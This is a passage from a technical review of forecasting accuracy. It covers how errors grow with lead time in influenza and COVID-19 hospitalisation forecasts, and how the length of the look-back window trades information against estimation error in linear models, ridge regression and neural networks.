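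In the same study, persistence had a national error of 0.47 at one week and above 1.0 by week four. This rough doubling fits the theory, but a one-week error 25 times smaller than the regression's is hard to believe. The two methods were probably scored on different scales. If so, readers can use the figures to judge how fast each error grew, but not which method was better.

*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) evaluates 20 weekly rounds of forecasts for 2025, each running 28 days ahead. It uses the continuous ranked probability score, which, like the WIS, measures the error of a whole distribution. The score got worse with lead time for most targets. The intervals were too wide, with 99.6 per cent of influenza outcomes falling inside the 95 per cent intervals. FluSight's accuracy also fell with lead time, although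 its forecasters were overconfident rather than overcautious.

### Why turning points hurt long leads most

Averages over a season combine quiet weeks, when almost any forecast is good, with a few weeks of rapid change. Suppose an epidemic is causing 1,000 hospital admissions a week, and admissions are growing by 30 per cent a week. A forecaster assumes that this growth will continue, but admissions peak after two weeks and then fall by 20 per cent a week.

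| Lead time (weeks) | Growth forecast | Persistence | Actual | Error of growth forecast | Error of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | 1,690 | 1,000 | 1,690 | 0 | 690 |
| 3 | 2,197 | 1,000 | 1,352 | 845 | 352 |
| 4 | 2,856 | 1,000 | 1,082 | 1,774 | 82 |

The growth forecast is perfect for two weeks but very bad by the fourth, when persistence happens to be nearly right. A longer lead also makes the turn more likely to fall between the forecast origin and the target week. The only one-week-ahead forecast that spans the turn is the one made at the peak, whereas four consecutive four-week-ahead forecasts span it.

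Even without a turning point, an error in the growth rate compounds as an epidemic grows. If true growth is 40 per cent a week and the forecaster assumes 30, the forecast is 7 per cent too low after one week and 26 per cent too low after four. By contrast, a shock in the autoregression with φ = 0.8 fades a little every week. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* describes it as generally accepted that accuracy degrades rapidly beyond a month, partly because transmission is non-linear and people change their behaviour.

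In the 2022–23 season, weekly national admissions passed 1,000 before October, reached 26,600 in early December and fell to 3,000 by the end of January. In the ensemble's worst week, its 95 per cent intervals contained 29 per cent of outcomes at one week ahead and 15 per cent at four weeks. In the flatter 2021–22 season, the lowest coverage was 75 per cent at one week and 62 per cent at four.

The failures were concentrated in a minority of weeks. At four weeks ahead in 2022–23, the ensemble's coverage averaged 78 per cent, but it was at least 90 per cent in 61 per cent of the weeks. In the remaining weeks, it must have averaged between 43 and 59 per cent. A planner who took the season's average as the reliability of any given forecast would have been too pessimistic in most weeks and much too optimistic in the weeks when coverage was low.

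Mathis and colleagues note that ensembles tend to predict too few admissions when they are rising steeply and too many when they are falling steeply, especially when the models' forecasts of the peak's timing are uncertain. The next season followed the same pattern. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, coverage was lowest for the week ending December 30, 2023, when national admissions peaked. The ensemble's 50 per cent interval also missed the rise in November and the decline in January.

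Forecasters can try to anticipate the peak from earlier seasons or follow the current trend until it changes. Both approaches went wrong in 2024–25, when weekly admissions had two peaks and reached their highest level in February, at more than 50,000, compared with fewer than 30,000 in each of the two previous seasons. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found in its *season summary 2025* that its models had mostly predicted the downturn far too early, as had good models from other teams. Errors near the peak were about twice as large as those before or after it.

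Redman and Mullany (2026), in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, took the other approach in the same season. Their model learns only from a recent window of data and extends the pattern. For the first five weeks it was more accurate than both the baseline and Carnegie Mellon's model, because admissions kept rising. Then it greatly overshot the peak. Over the season, its average WIS for states was 191, worse than the baseline's 163. When Redman and Mullany retrospectively capped every forecast at the highest level of the two previous seasons, the score improved to 142.5. They point out that the cap was too low for such a severe season.

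In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave 29 language models 12 weeks of measles counts from the early, rising part of a season and asked for forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead. The data covered 1,339 seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. At two weeks, models with higher scores on general benchmarks tended to make better forecasts (rank correlation 0.64). That advantage was gone by eight weeks, and at 16 weeks the higher-scoring models tended to make worse forecasts (−0.42).

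The more capable models had detected the growth and raised the upper end of their forecasts to match, which helped until the epidemics peaked. The reversal did not appear on influenza data, where growth was less explosive, so it does not directly explain FluSight's errors. But it shows that accuracy at two weeks can be a poor guide to which forecaster to trust at 16 weeks.

Extra data can help if they show which phase an epidemic is in. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) reports that outpatient illness rates were a useful second input for forecasting hospital admissions, particularly three and four weeks ahead.

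### Three more seasons

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, scored the FluSight ensemble in three successive seasons. These are the results for states and territories, averaged over the four leads, with skill calculated from the two WIS columns:

| Season | WIS, ensemble | WIS, baseline | Skill | 95% coverage, ensemble | 95% coverage, baseline |
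|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 62 | 85 | 0.27 | 81.2 | 67.8 |
| 2023–24 | 43 | 57 | 0.25 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| 2024–25 | 75 | 125 | 0.40 | 91.4 | 77.8 |

The 2024–25 season was the ensemble's worst by absolute error but easily its best by skill, because persistence did even worse when admissions climbed so high and changed so fast. This is the baseline effect from the theory, but between seasons instead of between leads. The table's first and third columns therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether forecasting has improved.

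The choice of weeks matters too. Frutos and colleagues left out the first six weeks of each season because they were comparing the ensemble with versions that needed those weeks for training. They reported 91.4 per cent coverage for the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals. In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) reported only 76 per cent coverage for its 90 per cent intervals in 2024–25. The different interval levels cannot account for a gap that large. The omitted weeks, when admissions were rising, may explain part of it.

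Delphi's comparison of its own models in 2024–25 comes closest to the theoretical pattern. Models with an autoregressive part generally lost less accuracy with lead time than the others. The exception was the "climatological" models, which ignore current conditions and forecast from values at the same time of year in past seasons. Their errors were large but almost the same at every lead, like those of the long-run mean in the autoregression example.

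One of Delphi's models combined climatology with a straight-line extension of the last four weeks. Climatology had a weight of 5 per cent at the shortest lead, rising in steps to 90 per cent at the longest. Delphi set this shift by hand, but the formula φ^h produces it automatically. The combination performed about as well as the other models while admissions were rising. It did worse at the peak and afterwards, probably because the season was larger and longer than those in its record.

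Europe's RespiCast project collected forecasts of respiratory illness for 26 countries, also one to four weeks ahead. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) found that over two winters the project's ensemble beat persistence in most countries and most rounds, though its prediction intervals were generally a little too narrow.

### Location and data revisions

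A national average can hide large differences between places. In 2021–22, the FluSight ensemble's relative WIS ranged from 0.58 in its best state or territory to 1.08 in its worst, so persistence would have been the better choice in some places. Individual models ranged from 0.46 to 12.58. CDC found in 2023–24 that models generally did better against the baseline in populous states such as Texas and California than in places with few people, such as Alaska. Small counts vary unpredictably from week to week, which limits how much any model can improve on the baseline.

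Hospitals correct their reports after first publication, so the latest weeks in a live forecaster's data may be wrong. In FluSight's first two hospital seasons, 94 per cent of corrections in 2021–22 and 83 per cent in 2022–23 changed a state's weekly count by fewer than 10 admissions. But even small corrections to the most recent weeks can matter a lot, because a growth rate depends on the difference between those weeks' counts. When Delphi reran one of its influenza models for 2024–25 with the corrected data and no other changes, the model's scores improved by about 20 per cent, mostly before and during the peak.

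That figure is useful for judging models tested after the fact. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) used a Google system that writes and improves forecasting code to predict COVID-19 admissions for 2024–25 at the same four leads. Its average WIS was 26, against 29 for the official ensemble of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. But the experiment was retrospective and used data available on May 1, 2025, while the ensemble made its forecasts live. If those data included corrections that the live teams never saw, the corrections alone could explain a 10 per cent advantage.

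Hindsight also helps forecasters choose a model. Lemaitre and Lessler entered their image-generation model in FluSight in 2023–24, and it ranked 24th of 27 in real time. A later version, run on the corrected data for the same season, ranked 5th of 33.

### Thirteen and 39 weeks ahead in retail

Retail forecasts usually extend much further than four weeks ahead, and their published scores tend to combine all lead times, as Zanotti's do. Bojer and Meldgaard (2021), in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, reviewed six contests on the data-science site Kaggle, only one of which used weekly data. In that contest, Walmart supplied 143 weeks of sales for 3,331 series, one for each department in each store, and asked for forecasts 1 to 39 weeks ahead. The contest ranked entries by a single weighted average of their absolute errors.

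The formula φ^(2h) roughly indicates how much such pooling can hide. The table shows the skill of a perfectly specified autoregression, relative to the long-run mean, when squared errors are averaged over every lead up to the horizon.

| Forecast horizon | Pooled skill, φ = 0.8 | Pooled skill, φ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 4 weeks | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 13 weeks | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 39 weeks | 0.05 | 0.23 |

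With φ = 0.8, the same model looks strong in a four-week evaluation and almost useless in a 39-week one, although its forecast for next week is equally good in both. For such a series, clever use of last week's sales would barely affect the ranking in a contest like Walmart's, and knowing when Christmas falls would affect it far more.

The shop can avoid the problem by recording 13 average errors, one for each lead, instead of one average for the whole quarter. It could then see, for example, that a new model improves forecasts for the first three weeks but not the other ten. Such a model may be useful if the shop can reorder every week, but of little use if it must place the whole quarter's order at once.

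## What a longer look-back window adds and costs

A longer look-back window gives each forecast more information, but leaves more parameters to estimate from fewer training pairs. These two effects are easiest to measure separately, starting with a forecaster who knows the process exactly and so has nothing to estimate.

### What each extra week adds

An extra week of input never makes this forecaster worse, because a useless week can have a weight of zero. If the process has a memory of P weeks, the irreducible error can fall until the window reaches P weeks and then stays the same. Under the shop's 80 per cent rule, for example, a two-year window does no better than a one-week window. Butera and colleagues point out that the forecaster may need all P weeks to reach the minimum, and that a model shared between many series needs more than P.

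The gain is more gradual in the earlier example of a slow-moving level with one-week blips, where extra weeks help average out the blips. If sales have a total variance of 400, the irreducible error one week ahead is 310 with a one-week window, 268 with four weeks and 263 with eight. Even older weeks still help slightly, but adding all of them would lower the error by less than 0.5.

In a *long-memory* series, correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. Godet (2007), in *Linear Prediction of Long-Memory Processes*, proved that for a standard process of this kind, the excess error from using only the last L values shrinks in proportion to 1/L, so doubling the window halves it. But the excess is small even for short windows, at roughly d²/L times the variance of the shocks, where d lies between 0 and 0.5 and is higher when correlations fade more slowly. With d = 0.4, values a year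 apart still have a correlation of about 0.3, yet a four-week window comes within 4 per cent of the lowest possible error.

A repeating pattern can delay most of the gain until the window is long. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) describes the extreme case, a series that repeats exactly. A linear model can forecast it without error once the window is as long as the cycle, by copying the value from one cycle ago. In *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a shorter window limits a forecaster who knows only what the window shows of the pattern. With a 52-week cycle and a 13-week window, three quarters of future weeks fall at points in the cycle that the forecaster hasn't seen. A trained model can do better, because its parameters can store the pattern.

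In practice, trained models recovered only part of what was missing. Cakiroglu and colleagues shortened the window of six neural networks from 96 steps (one day) to 12 (three hours) on two electricity data sets with readings every 15 minutes. The average squared error rose from 0.332 to 0.834 where the daily cycle was strong, but only from 0.181 to 0.228 where it was weak.

### The cost in a linear model

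The shop has to estimate its model, and the cost of doing so is easiest to calculate for least squares, which chooses the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the training pairs. Suppose it regresses each week's sales on the sales of the previous L weeks. There are then k = L coefficients and, for one-week-ahead forecasts, N = 156 − L training pairs. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the expected squared error on new data, a result they credit to Breiman and Freedman (1983):

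expected error = (s² + signal in the omitted lags) × (N − 1)/(N − k − 1).

Here s² is the variance of the shocks. The first bracket is the error of a forecaster who knows the best coefficients for these k lags, and it falls as the window grows. The second factor is the increase in error from having to estimate those coefficients. Each estimate is affected by chance correlation between its lag and the training targets, which adds noise to every new forecast. A useful lag adds as much estimation error as a useless one. If none of the omitted lags matter, the expected error is s²(N − 1)/(N − k − 1).

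The table applies the formula to the series with a slow level and blips.

| Look-back window L | Training pairs N | Error with known coefficients | Estimation factor | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 310 | 1.01 | 312 |
| 2 | 154 | 283 | 1.01 | 287 |
| 4 | 152 | 268 | 1.03 | 275 |
| 5 | 151 | 265 | 1.03 | 274 |
| 8 | 148 | 263 | 1.06 | 278 |
| 26 | 130 | 262 | 1.25 | 329 |
| 52 | 104 | 262 | 2.02 | 530 |
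| 78 | 78 | 262 | infinite | infinite |

The error is lowest with a five-week window. With 26 weeks the model does worse than with one, and with 52 it does worse than always forecasting the average, which has an error of 400. At 78 weeks the model has as many coefficients as training pairs, so least squares fits the training data perfectly, noise included, and the expected error on new data is infinite.

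The shop would not notice this from the training data. With 52 lags, the average squared error on the training pairs would be only half of s², about a quarter of the error on new weeks.

Estimating 52 coefficients from 152 pairs would give a factor of 1.53, and losing 48 of those pairs to the longer window raises it to 2.02. A longer training history reduces both effects, provided the older weeks come from the same process. With ten years of sales, the factor for a 52-week window is 1.13. The best window is then seven weeks instead of five, because the seventh week's small contribution now outweighs the error it adds.

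Long memory makes little difference. For the series with d = 0.4 and three years of data, the same calculation again gives a best window of about five weeks, even though older weeks remain informative however far back they are.

The formula assumes that the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and that each training pair is a fresh draw. In an autoregression, neighbouring lags are correlated and the pairs share most of their weeks, so the table is only approximate. Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, studied the realistic case of forecasting the same series used to estimate the autoregression. They proved that in large samples the extra error approaches (k/N)s² plus the loss from omitted lags. For four lags this gives a penalty of 2.6 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent from the exact formula.

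Their proof requires the number of lags to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of observations. For the shop, that square root is about 12, so the table's figures for 26 and 52 weeks are much rougher than those in the first five rows. The result also requires a stationary series. For a random walk, which is not stationary, Ing and Wei cite a finding that the extra error is about 15 per cent of what it would be if the forecaster applied the estimated coefficient to a separate, independent series.

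With a window longer than 78 weeks, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and a common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Belkin and colleagues show that the expected error falls again as more inputs are added beyond this point, a pattern called *double descent*. This is little help to the shop, because with a 104-week window and 52 pairs the noise factor is 2.02 again, and for uncorrelated inputs the model also misses half of the signal.

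### Making long windows cheaper

*Regularisation* discourages large coefficients, which reduces the overfitting that a longer window can cause. Ridge regression, for example, minimises the squared error on the training pairs plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. This shrinks all the coefficients towards zero, so chance correlations distort the forecasts less, but the estimates of genuine effects shrink too.

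Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, derived the best penalty for independent, normally distributed inputs with equal variances. The best λ is k·s² divided by the sum of the squared true coefficients, so the penalty should be stronger with more lags, more noise or weaker effects. The next table uses a large-sample version of their error formula and assumes that the signal has 0.52 times the variance of the shocks, as in the level-and-blips example with a long window.

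| Look-back window L | Least squares, error ÷ s² | Best ridge penalty, error ÷ s² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 26 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 52 | 2.02 | 1.29 |
| 78 | infinite | 1.38 |

A flat forecast of the average would score 1.52 on this scale. With 52 lags, ridge regression scores 1.29, while least squares does worse than the flat forecast. But 1.29 is still an error of about 338 units, compared with 274 for least squares with five lags. The shop also doesn't know the best penalty, so it has to choose one by testing on held-out weeks.

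Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that, with the best penalty, a larger model is never worse than a smaller one trained on the same number of examples. In their setting, each added input carries an equal share of the signal on average, but old weeks of sales usually carry less than recent ones. A longer window also reduces the number of examples, so the result doesn't justify using very long windows.

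The shop could instead require the coefficients to shrink at a constant rate with each week further back. The ideal weights for the level and blips follow this pattern, starting at 0.23 for the latest week and shrinking by 28 per cent a week, much as in exponential smoothing. A model with this restriction has only two parameters to estimate, however long its window. Its expected error would be about 266, lower than in any row of the least-squares table. A long window therefore raises the error mainly when each week's coefficient is estimated separately.

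### A theory for neural networks

Neural networks also share parameters across their inputs, so the number of lags is a poor guide to the drawbacks of a long window for them. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of the trade-off in window length that covers neural networks too.

Shi and colleagues treat each stretch of L consecutive values as a point in an *intrinsic space*. This space has d dimensions, where d is how many numbers are needed to describe such a stretch with little loss. A year of weekly sales consists of 52 numbers, but if sales follow a smooth curve, ten might describe it almost as well. Longer stretches need more dimensions, and Shi and colleagues argue that d grows roughly in proportion to L.

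They assume that shortening the window removes some dimensions of this space and leaves the others nearly unchanged. They also assume that the future is a smooth function of the whole past, plus noise. Their last assumption is that some dimensions matter much more than others, and that the variance of the i-th most important dimension is proportional to 1/i^α for some α above 1.

Next, they split the expected squared error into two parts:

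total error = Bayesian error + approximation error.

The *Bayesian error* is the error of the best possible forecast from L values. The *approximation error* is the average squared gap between this ideal forecast and the trained model's forecast. The two add up exactly to the total error because the ideal forecast's errors average to zero for every input, so they are uncorrelated with the gap.

The Bayesian error comes from noise, which no window can remove, and from the dimensions that the window is too short to capture. The error from the missing dimensions is proportional to 1/d^(α−1), so if α is 2, doubling d halves it.

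Shi and colleagues analyze the approximation error by treating a network as dividing the intrinsic space into m regions and making a linear forecast in each. With plenty of data, the error has one term for regions that are too coarse and another for noise in the training data. The noise term is proportional to m·d/N, where N is the number of training examples. With a single region, this is essentially the k/N penalty of least squares.

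If data are scarce, the network can do little better than find the most similar past example and copy what followed. The approximation error is then proportional to d × N^(−2/d), where N is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. Ten times as much data cuts this error by 90 per cent with two dimensions but by only 37 per cent with ten, because in many dimensions even the most similar example is usually far away.

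Minimising the total gives the best number of dimensions, and so indirectly the best window:

- With plenty of data and a large model, the best d is proportional to (N/m)^(1/α). If α is 2, four times as much data doubles it. A larger model has a shorter best window, because it has more to estimate.
- With plenty of data and a small model, the best d depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the amount of data.
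- With scarce data, the best d is proportional to ln N / ln ln N, which grows very slowly. Going from 150 examples to 1,500 raises it by only 18 per cent.

A single weekly series is probably scarce data for any flexible network. Neighbouring examples overlap, so Shi and colleagues estimate the effective number of independent examples as roughly the number of examples divided by the window length (N/L), and compare this with the number of regions. With an eight-week window, the shop has 148 pairs for one-week-ahead forecasts, or about 18 effective examples. That may be enough for a linear model, which has one region, but not for a network with 50.

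The shop can't use the theory to calculate how many weeks to include, because the constants in its formulas are unknown. Several of the formulas are also upper bounds or rough approximations, and the window that minimises a bound may not minimise the error itself. The theory's testable predictions are about the direction of effects, and the main one is that the best window gets longer as the amount of training data increases.

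### The 2024 experiments

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on eight public data sets, with readings taken at intervals from ten minutes to a day. They trained linear models and several kinds of neural network to forecast 192 steps ahead, varying the window length and the amount of training data. For each amount of data, they found a best window length, beyond which the error rose. This best length increased as they added data.

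The effect of model size also broadly fitted the theory. Widening a simple network with one hidden layer still improved accuracy and hardly changed the best window. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, was already large enough to overfit, and its wider versions did best with shorter windows.

The most striking comparison used one linear model on two data sets. On daily exchange rates, the best window was under 30 days even with all the training data. On hourly electricity data, it was over 300 hours with only 11 per cent of the training data. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a faster decline in importance across the dimensions of the exchange-rate data (a larger α). A simpler explanation is that exchange rates behave much like random walks, for which a forecaster needs only the latest value. Electricity use has daily and weekly cycles, and 300 hours cover nearly two weeks. Both explanations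 predict a longer window for electricity, so the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

None of the eight data sets is weekly, and even the exchange-rate data have 5,120 days for training, 33 times as many observations as the shop has. Other tests do use weekly data. For example, *Beyond MSE* (2025) tested windows of 52 to 208 weeks on influenza data, and accuracy was sensitive to the window length.

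### Does the error always fall and then rise?

If the error had a single lowest point, the shop could find the best window by lengthening it until the error stopped falling. *Optimal Look-back Horizon for Time Series Forecasting in Federated Learning* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, presents a proof that the error has this shape. Federated learning trains one model on data from several owners, such as rival shops, without pooling the raw data, but the paper's main argument applies to each owner separately.

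Tang and colleagues assume that each series is the sum of sine waves, an autoregression, a straight-line trend and normally distributed noise. Like Shi and colleagues, they split the error into a Bayesian error and an approximation error. The Bayesian error never rises as the window lengthens, and it levels off once the window covers the autoregression's memory and the main cycles. The approximation error eventually rises, because the number of dimensions grows while the effective number of examples shrinks.

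By their theorem, the total error falls until the window reaches a length H* and rises afterwards if each step added before H* lowers the Bayesian error by at least a small threshold δ, and each step added from H* onwards raises the approximation error by at least δ.

The proof has a gap because the conditions allow the approximation error to rise faster than the Bayesian error falls before H*. In the least-squares example, both conditions hold at H* = 6 with δ = 1 and at H* = 9 with δ = 0.1, but the total error is lowest at five weeks. The theorem would hold with the added condition that, before H*, the approximation error always rises by less than the Bayesian error falls.

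Weekly data may well violate that stronger condition. If sales depend on the last few weeks and on the same week a year ago, the Bayesian error falls quickly at first, barely falls for most of a year, and then drops sharply at around 52 weeks. The total error can therefore have one low point at a few weeks and another at about a year, and a shop that stopped at the first would miss the second. With ordinary least squares and three years of data, the second would be lower only if the year-old sales roughly halved the Bayesian error. A model that used only the last five weeks and the week a year ago would have an estimation factor of just 1.06.

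Other assumptions are doubtful for weekly series. A few smooth sine waves fit a gentle summer peak well but fit a one-week Christmas spike poorly. Tang and colleagues say that their model leaves out regime switches and non-linear seasonal patterns, that long memory or near-random-walk behaviour may cause problems for it, and that their treatment of overlapping windows may overstate the effective sample size.

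They take the best window to be the longer of the autoregression's memory and the length needed to cover most of the seasonal variation. But they measure memory by how long a shock takes to fade. With the cutoff at 95 per cent faded, the window is 14 weeks for the shop's 80 per cent rule and 59 weeks with φ = 0.95, although in both cases each week depends directly on only the week before.

### Longer leads and slower patterns

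The best window can also depend on the lead time. Suppose half the variance in a shop's sales comes from a slow component with φ = 0.98, such as the gradual growth of a neighbourhood, and half from a fast one with φ = 0.6, such as the effects of a promotion. The shop forecasts using only its average sales over the last few weeks, scaled optimally. The table shows the skill of this forecast relative to forecasting the long-run mean.

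| Weeks in the average | Skill 1 week ahead | Skill 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 13 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 26 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The latest week's sales are the best guide to next week's because both the fast and slow components will mostly persist. The fast component's current value will have faded 13 weeks from now, so for a forecast that far ahead it is noise that hides the slow component. Averaging sales over the last 13 weeks removes much of that noise.

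The effect depends on the series having patterns of different speeds. In the example with the level and blips, only the level carries over into future weeks. The ideal forecast at every lead is therefore a multiple of the same estimate of the level, so a longer lead is no reason to use a longer window. Long-memory series mix patterns of many speeds. For these series, Godet found that the excess error from cutting off the past grows with lead time, in proportion to h^(2d)/L. With d = 0.4, a 13-week-ahead forecast needs a window nearly eight times as long as a one-week-ahead forecast to keep this excess equally small.

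Estimation error has the opposite effect. A direct 13-week-ahead forecast has 12 fewer training pairs than a one-week-ahead forecast, which raises the least-squares factor for a 52-week window from 2.02 to 2.33, and its targets contain more noise. In Shi and colleagues' theory, noisier targets make the best window shorter as the forecast gets longer, if nothing else changes. Their experiments kept the forecast length fixed, and they left its effect on the best window to future work.

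Cakiroglu and colleagues did vary it, in 1,656 training runs on artificial series with a single repeating pattern. They gave a linear model an extra component that looked up similar stretches in the training record, and noted how long the model's own window had to be before the lookup stopped helping. Across 20 combinations of cycle length and forecast horizon, this window length had a correlation of 0.71 with cycle length and −0.23 with the horizon. The series had no slower pattern that could improve longer forecasts, so the result fits the example with the level and blips. But the horizon did affect how much a short window hurt accuracy. With a 64-step cycle, the lookup reduced the error by up to 9 per cent for 4-step forecasts and up to 17 per cent for 32-step forecasts.

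## Experiments with longer look-back windows

Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether neural networks can make good use of long inputs. Most of the argument concerns *transformers*, the type of network behind language models. A transformer relies on *attention*, which scores each position in the input, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the positions' contents. In principle, it can pick out the few useful hours or weeks in a long record and ignore the rest.

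In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), Zeng and colleagues found that several transformers did not improve with longer windows, while a linear model did. The linear model's improvement suggested that the older data was useful and that the transformers were failing to use it. DLinear, a linear model introduced in the paper, splits the input into a moving average and a remainder, each with its own set of weights.

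PatchTST, a transformer published by Nie and colleagues in 2023, did improve with longer windows. It reads *patches*, short runs of consecutive values, instead of single values. With 16-step patches that start 8 steps apart, a 720-step input becomes about 90 positions instead of 720. It was still unclear how long a window could get before it stopped helping.

### Weekly influenza data

The usual weekly benchmark is a US record of influenza-like illness with seven series and 966 weeks. *Beyond MSE* tested six window lengths on it, from 52 to 208 weeks, for forecasts of 24, 36, 48 and 60 weeks. The model was a version of DLinear that predicts probabilities for ranges of values. On most of the study's data sets sampled hourly or more often, longer windows reduced the error, with diminishing returns. The influenza errors were more sensitive to window length and followed no general rule, so the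 paper recommends tuning the length case by case.

The paper used a 104-week look-back window for its main comparison because the record is short. With that window, the squared error was 0.570 for 24-week forecasts, 0.749 for 36 weeks, 1.180 for 48 weeks and 1.282 for 60 weeks.

This sensitivity is unsurprising because a longer window gives DLinear more weights to estimate and fewer training examples. Suppose 70 per cent of the record, or 676 weeks, goes to training, which is a common choice. For 60-week forecasts, lengthening the window from 52 weeks to the longest, 208 weeks, quadruples DLinear's weights from 6,240 to 24,960 and reduces the training pairs per series by 28 per cent, from 565 to 409. If a fifth of the record goes to testing, the test period covers fewer than four influenza seasons, so one unusual season could decide which window looks best.

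Zheng, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiology-informed Graph Neural Network for Heterogeneity-aware Epidemic Forecasting*, tested windows of 20 to 60 weeks. Their model, HeatGNN, is a graph neural network, which passes information between linked places. It combines a map of neighbouring places with a second network of places where the disease seems to be spreading in similar ways. They used three weekly influenza data sets:

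| Data set | Places | Weeks | Effect of a longer window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese prefectures | 47 | 348 | Error fell steadily |
| US regions | 10 | 785 | Almost none |
| US states | 49 | 360 | Lowest error at 60 weeks |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that lengthening the window helps up to a threshold, after which it helps little. Longer windows did no clear harm on any of the three data sets, but the longest window tested, 60 weeks, is fairly short.

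The results fit the theory that more training data should favour longer windows, when data is measured in training pairs. The model learns from all the places together, so the US regions supply the fewest pairs despite having by far the longest record. With 60 per cent of each record used for training, a 20-week window and forecasts five weeks ahead, the regions supply about 4,500 pairs, the prefectures about 8,600 and the states about 9,400. The prefectures and states benefited from longer windows, and the regions did not. However, neighbouring places have similar epidemics, so these pairs contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

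The result in the US states may also occur because windows longer than about 50 weeks include the same point in the previous season. The test periods for the prefectures and the states each last only about 70 weeks, which is too short to choose between these explanations.

Zheng and colleagues gave every model a 20-week window in their main comparison of HeatGNN with 17 other models. Their tests suggest that this was too short for HeatGNN on two of the three data sets. The other models might also have improved with a longer window, but not necessarily by the same amount, so the ranking may hold only for 20-week windows.

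### Hourly and daily data up to 720 steps

Most window experiments use data sampled much more often than weekly, so their step counts do not carry over directly to weekly series. A 720-hour window covers 30 daily cycles, while covering 30 yearly cycles with weekly data would take about 1,565 weeks.

*LETS Forecast* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2025) tested look-back windows of 192, 288, 336, 512 and 720 steps for 96-step forecasts. The data were hourly and 15-minute readings from electricity transformers (ETTh1 and ETTm2) and daily exchange rates. The paper's model, DeepEDM, makes a first forecast with a small network, then refines it by finding earlier moments that resemble the current one and using what followed them. A longer window gives it more such moments to choose from. Accuracy generally improved up to 512 steps and was worse at 720.

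Two other sets of results in the same paper suggest how much the window matters. In one, the window was always twice the forecast length, so 96-step forecasts used 192 steps. In the other, Majeedi and colleagues used the best of four window lengths, 96, 192, 336 and 512 steps. The table compares the squared errors for 96-step forecasts.

| Data set | Interval | 192-step window | Best of four windows | Change |
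|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1 hour | 0.365 | 0.356 | −2% |
| ETTh2 | 1 hour | 0.289 | 0.275 | −5% |
| ETTm1 | 15 minutes | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0% |
| ETTm2 | 15 minutes | 0.169 | 0.164 | −3% |
| Electricity | 1 hour | 0.137 | 0.133 | −3% |
| Traffic | 1 hour | 0.383 | 0.360 | −6% |
| Weather | 10 minutes | 0.158 | 0.145 | −8% |

Choosing the window lowered the error by 0 to 8 per cent. These figures are rough, because the two experiments may also differ in other settings, but they suggest that the exact length of the window matters fairly little once it covers a day or more of such data.

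Majeedi and colleagues attribute the worse results at 720 steps to distribution shift, meaning that the oldest values in the window no longer resemble recent ones. They did not test this explanation. Shift should depend on how much time has passed, and 512 steps cover about five days of 15-minute readings, three weeks of hourly readings or two years of trading days. It would therefore be a coincidence if old data became harmful after the same number of steps in each case. A limit in the model or its training is at least as plausible. However, they tested no window between 512 and 720 steps, so the points at which results start to worsen may differ more than they appear to.

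Some models need few weights for a long window because they build in the data's main cycle. *TA-SparseMG* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from one of these, SparseTSF. With hourly data and a daily cycle, SparseTSF forecasts 9 a.m. values from earlier 9 a.m. values, and it treats each hour of the day this way, with the same weights. A 720-hour window supplies 30 past values for each hour of the day, and a 96-hour forecast needs four future ones. A linear version would therefore have 30 × 4 = 120 weights, compared with 69,120 for a model with a separate weight for each pair of input and output steps.

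Liu and colleagues gave all ten models in their comparison a 720-step window. For 96-step forecasts on ETTh1, TA-SparseMG had a squared error of 0.354, SparseTSF 0.372, PatchTST 0.375 and DLinear 0.381. Very different kinds of model can therefore work with a window this long. But the saving depends on having many repeats of the cycle, and a three-year weekly record would supply only three past values for each week of the year.

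### Comparisons at one fixed length

Many published comparisons give every model the same window, most often 96 steps. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this favours some models over others. On the Weather data, for example, the Crossformer model was more accurate than the TimeMixer model with a 96-step window but less accurate with a 336-step window. The paper also criticises tests of the IRPA method that varied IRPA's window but kept its competitors at 96 steps.

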